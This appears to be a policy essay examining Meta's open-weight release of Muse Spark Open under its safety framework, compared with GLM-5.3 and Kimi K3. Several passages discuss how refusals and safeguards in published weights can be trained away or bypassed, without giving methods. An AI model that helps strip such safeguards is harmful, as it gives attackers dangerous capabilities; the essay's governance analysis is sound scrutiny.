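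Meta released the weights a little over nine weeks after promising them. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 and describes fine-tuning software released alongside it. The software has legitimate uses, but it can also make the safeguards easier to remove. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. The announcement doesn't give a risk rating for any domain or say whether Meta tried to train the safeguards away. It refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

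The model could have passed in several ways:

- Meta may have found safeguards that survive retraining. That would be an important technical advance, and a company that had made one would probably announce it more prominently.
- It may have tested the model mainly as shipped, and treated strong refusals as enough.
- It may have changed the rules. Meta now calls the document the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and the announcement doesn't explain whether the thresholds are still those of April.
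- It may have decided that the release added little risk, given the open models already available.

If Meta's safeguards survive retraining, the framework may have forced the company to solve a hard problem before releasing the model. If Meta tested only the released version or loosened the thresholds, the critics are right that the framework doesn't stop releases Meta wants to make.

The last possibility is the most defensible. By October, people could download Kimi K3, which was about as good at biology as the original Muse Spark, and GLM-5.3, which was very good at building exploits. Muse Spark 1.1 scored higher than Kimi K3 on four of the six tests in the table and lower on the other two, mostly by a few points. So Muse Spark Open may well have added little risk. But that wouldn't keep it below High under the April framework, because a second dangerous model can still be a material factor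 in an attack. If Meta relied on marginal risk, it should say so and publish the comparison, as it did for Glimmer.

The full evaluation report could distinguish between these explanations. For Muse Spark 1.1, Meta tested a "Helpful" variant that had never learned to refuse. The same test on Muse Spark Open, along with results for a version that Meta had trained further in biology and hacking, would show what an attacker can get from the published weights. The date of those tests also matters, because if Meta ran them after August 10, it had publicly promised the release before it knew the results. It could still have broken the promise, but that would have somewhat damaged its reputation.

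Meta had published full reports on its closed models, including Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covered a variant of Muse Spark. Meta should have published the open model's full report before announcing the model, because outsiders' objections are most useful before a model is published. Meta can't withdraw the model now because other people have already posted copies, such as Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

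It is also unclear whether Meta's independent directors have taken up the role in release decisions that Zuckerberg promised them in August. Muse Spark Open was an obvious case for them to consider, but Meta's announcement attributes the decision to the framework and doesn't mention the directors. It therefore doesn't show whether they had approved any criteria or reviewed this release. The criteria and a dated record of the directors' vote would settle this.

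### The commercial explanation

Meta had newer models by the time it released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. It released version 1.3 on September 2 and wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It then launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, which it is keeping closed. Wang explained that Meta generally doesn't open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Bloomberg, cited in Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

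A simple commercial policy would produce the same pattern. Meta sells access to its best models and gives away an older one to attract developers. Wang also told Bloomberg that he wants the center of open AI development to remain in the United States and would welcome Chinese developers using Muse Spark Open. These are plausible reasons to publish a model, but they are unrelated to how dangerous it is.

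Meta's rule against releasing the weights of its "most advanced" model can't be a risk threshold, because the danger of Muse Spark 1.2 doesn't depend on whether Meta has something better to sell. The rule may still have some safety value, since ten weeks of hosted use gave Meta a chance to see how people misused the model and gave defenders time to prepare. But it would let Meta publish Muse Wonder once Wonder had a successor, however dangerous Wonder was. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's argument that leading companies shouldn't keep their most powerful models for themselves.

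Kitson suggests that Meta also wanted to use the exemptions for open-source models in the EU's AI Act. This motive fits Glimmer, which has a permissive license, better than Muse Spark Open. The exemptions don't apply to models that pose systemic risk, and Muse Spark Open's license restricts commercial use.

Made-up probabilities can illustrate how much these decisions should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the framework or commercial strategy determines which models Meta opens. Keeping Muse Spark closed was likely either way, say 95% if the framework decides and 80% if strategy does, so it raises the probability that the framework decides only from 50% to 54%. Opening Muse Spark 1.2 is much stronger evidence. If that had a 20% chance under the framework theory and a 70% chance under the strategy theory, the probability should drop to about 25%. A reader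 who thinks Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had made the release fairly harmless might replace the 20% with 50% and end up at 46%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how Meta justified the October release, which the evaluation report should explain.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

Z.ai had no published safety framework of its own when it let vetted partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. The open-weight framework that its employees helped write came out only in November, so it can't have governed the decision. Z.ai may have used similar rules internally. It may also have wanted to avoid government restrictions or impress corporate customers. Since a developer can be this cautious without a published framework, Meta's caution with its hosted models isn't strong evidence that its framework caused that caution.

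The staged release of GLM-5.3 apparently made little difference to what attackers eventually got, since Anthropic still found the safeguards easy to bypass in September. Z.ai had promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. That restriction works on a hosted service, but it can't stop someone with the weights from training those functions back in or removing the refusals that hide them.

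The partners may still have found problems that Z.ai fixed, and any delay gave defenders a little more time. Comparing the version the partners tested with the published weights would show whether the model itself had changed. Z.ai could also publish what the partners reported and what it did in response. The most important question is whether any result would have made Z.ai cancel the last stage. If publication was certain from the start, the staging was only a delay. The same is true of Meta's nine weeks, some of which Meta may have spent on work unrelated to safety, such as getting the model to run on two Apple desktop computers.

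Moonshot AI seems to have done less in public. METR doesn't count it among the twelve companies with published frameworks, and before outsiders could examine Kimi K3's weights, it had announced that they would be released at the end of July. The most useful evidence about the model's risks comes from other organizations' work, including CAISI's hacking tests and Meta's biology scores. Moonshot may have assessed the model privately, but without a stated threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it considered withholding the model or what would have persuaded it to.

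Meta and Moonshot both published weights that might be dangerous without their safeguards. But Meta had already published a rule and a series of ratings, so outsiders can ask how Muse Spark 1.2 passed. They have no similar way to challenge Moonshot's decision. A light framework is therefore more useful than none, even if it didn't prevent the release.

### Models that never came out

The public record could understate how much frameworks constrain developers. If a company abandons an open release early because of its framework, it has little reason to announce the decision. Engineers may also decide not to propose a release that they expect to fail the tests. Outsiders mostly see models that passed, so even a fairly strict framework could appear never to have prevented a release.

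The opposite bias is also possible, because a company that closes a model for commercial reasons can describe the decision as a safety measure. Muse Wonder might be too dangerous to publish, or just too commercially valuable. Wang cited both security and performance, without indicating which would have been enough alone. With only a few decisions to study, all from one company that has a published framework, even one well-documented case could change the conclusions.

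Meta could provide such a case by keeping a record of every frontier model it considers for open release. Each entry would note who proposed the release, the results of tests with safeguards removed, who made the decision and what would change it. Meta could publish the entries six months later, without technical details that would help attackers. Its current preparedness reports come out with releases, so they don't cover models it decides to withhold entirely.
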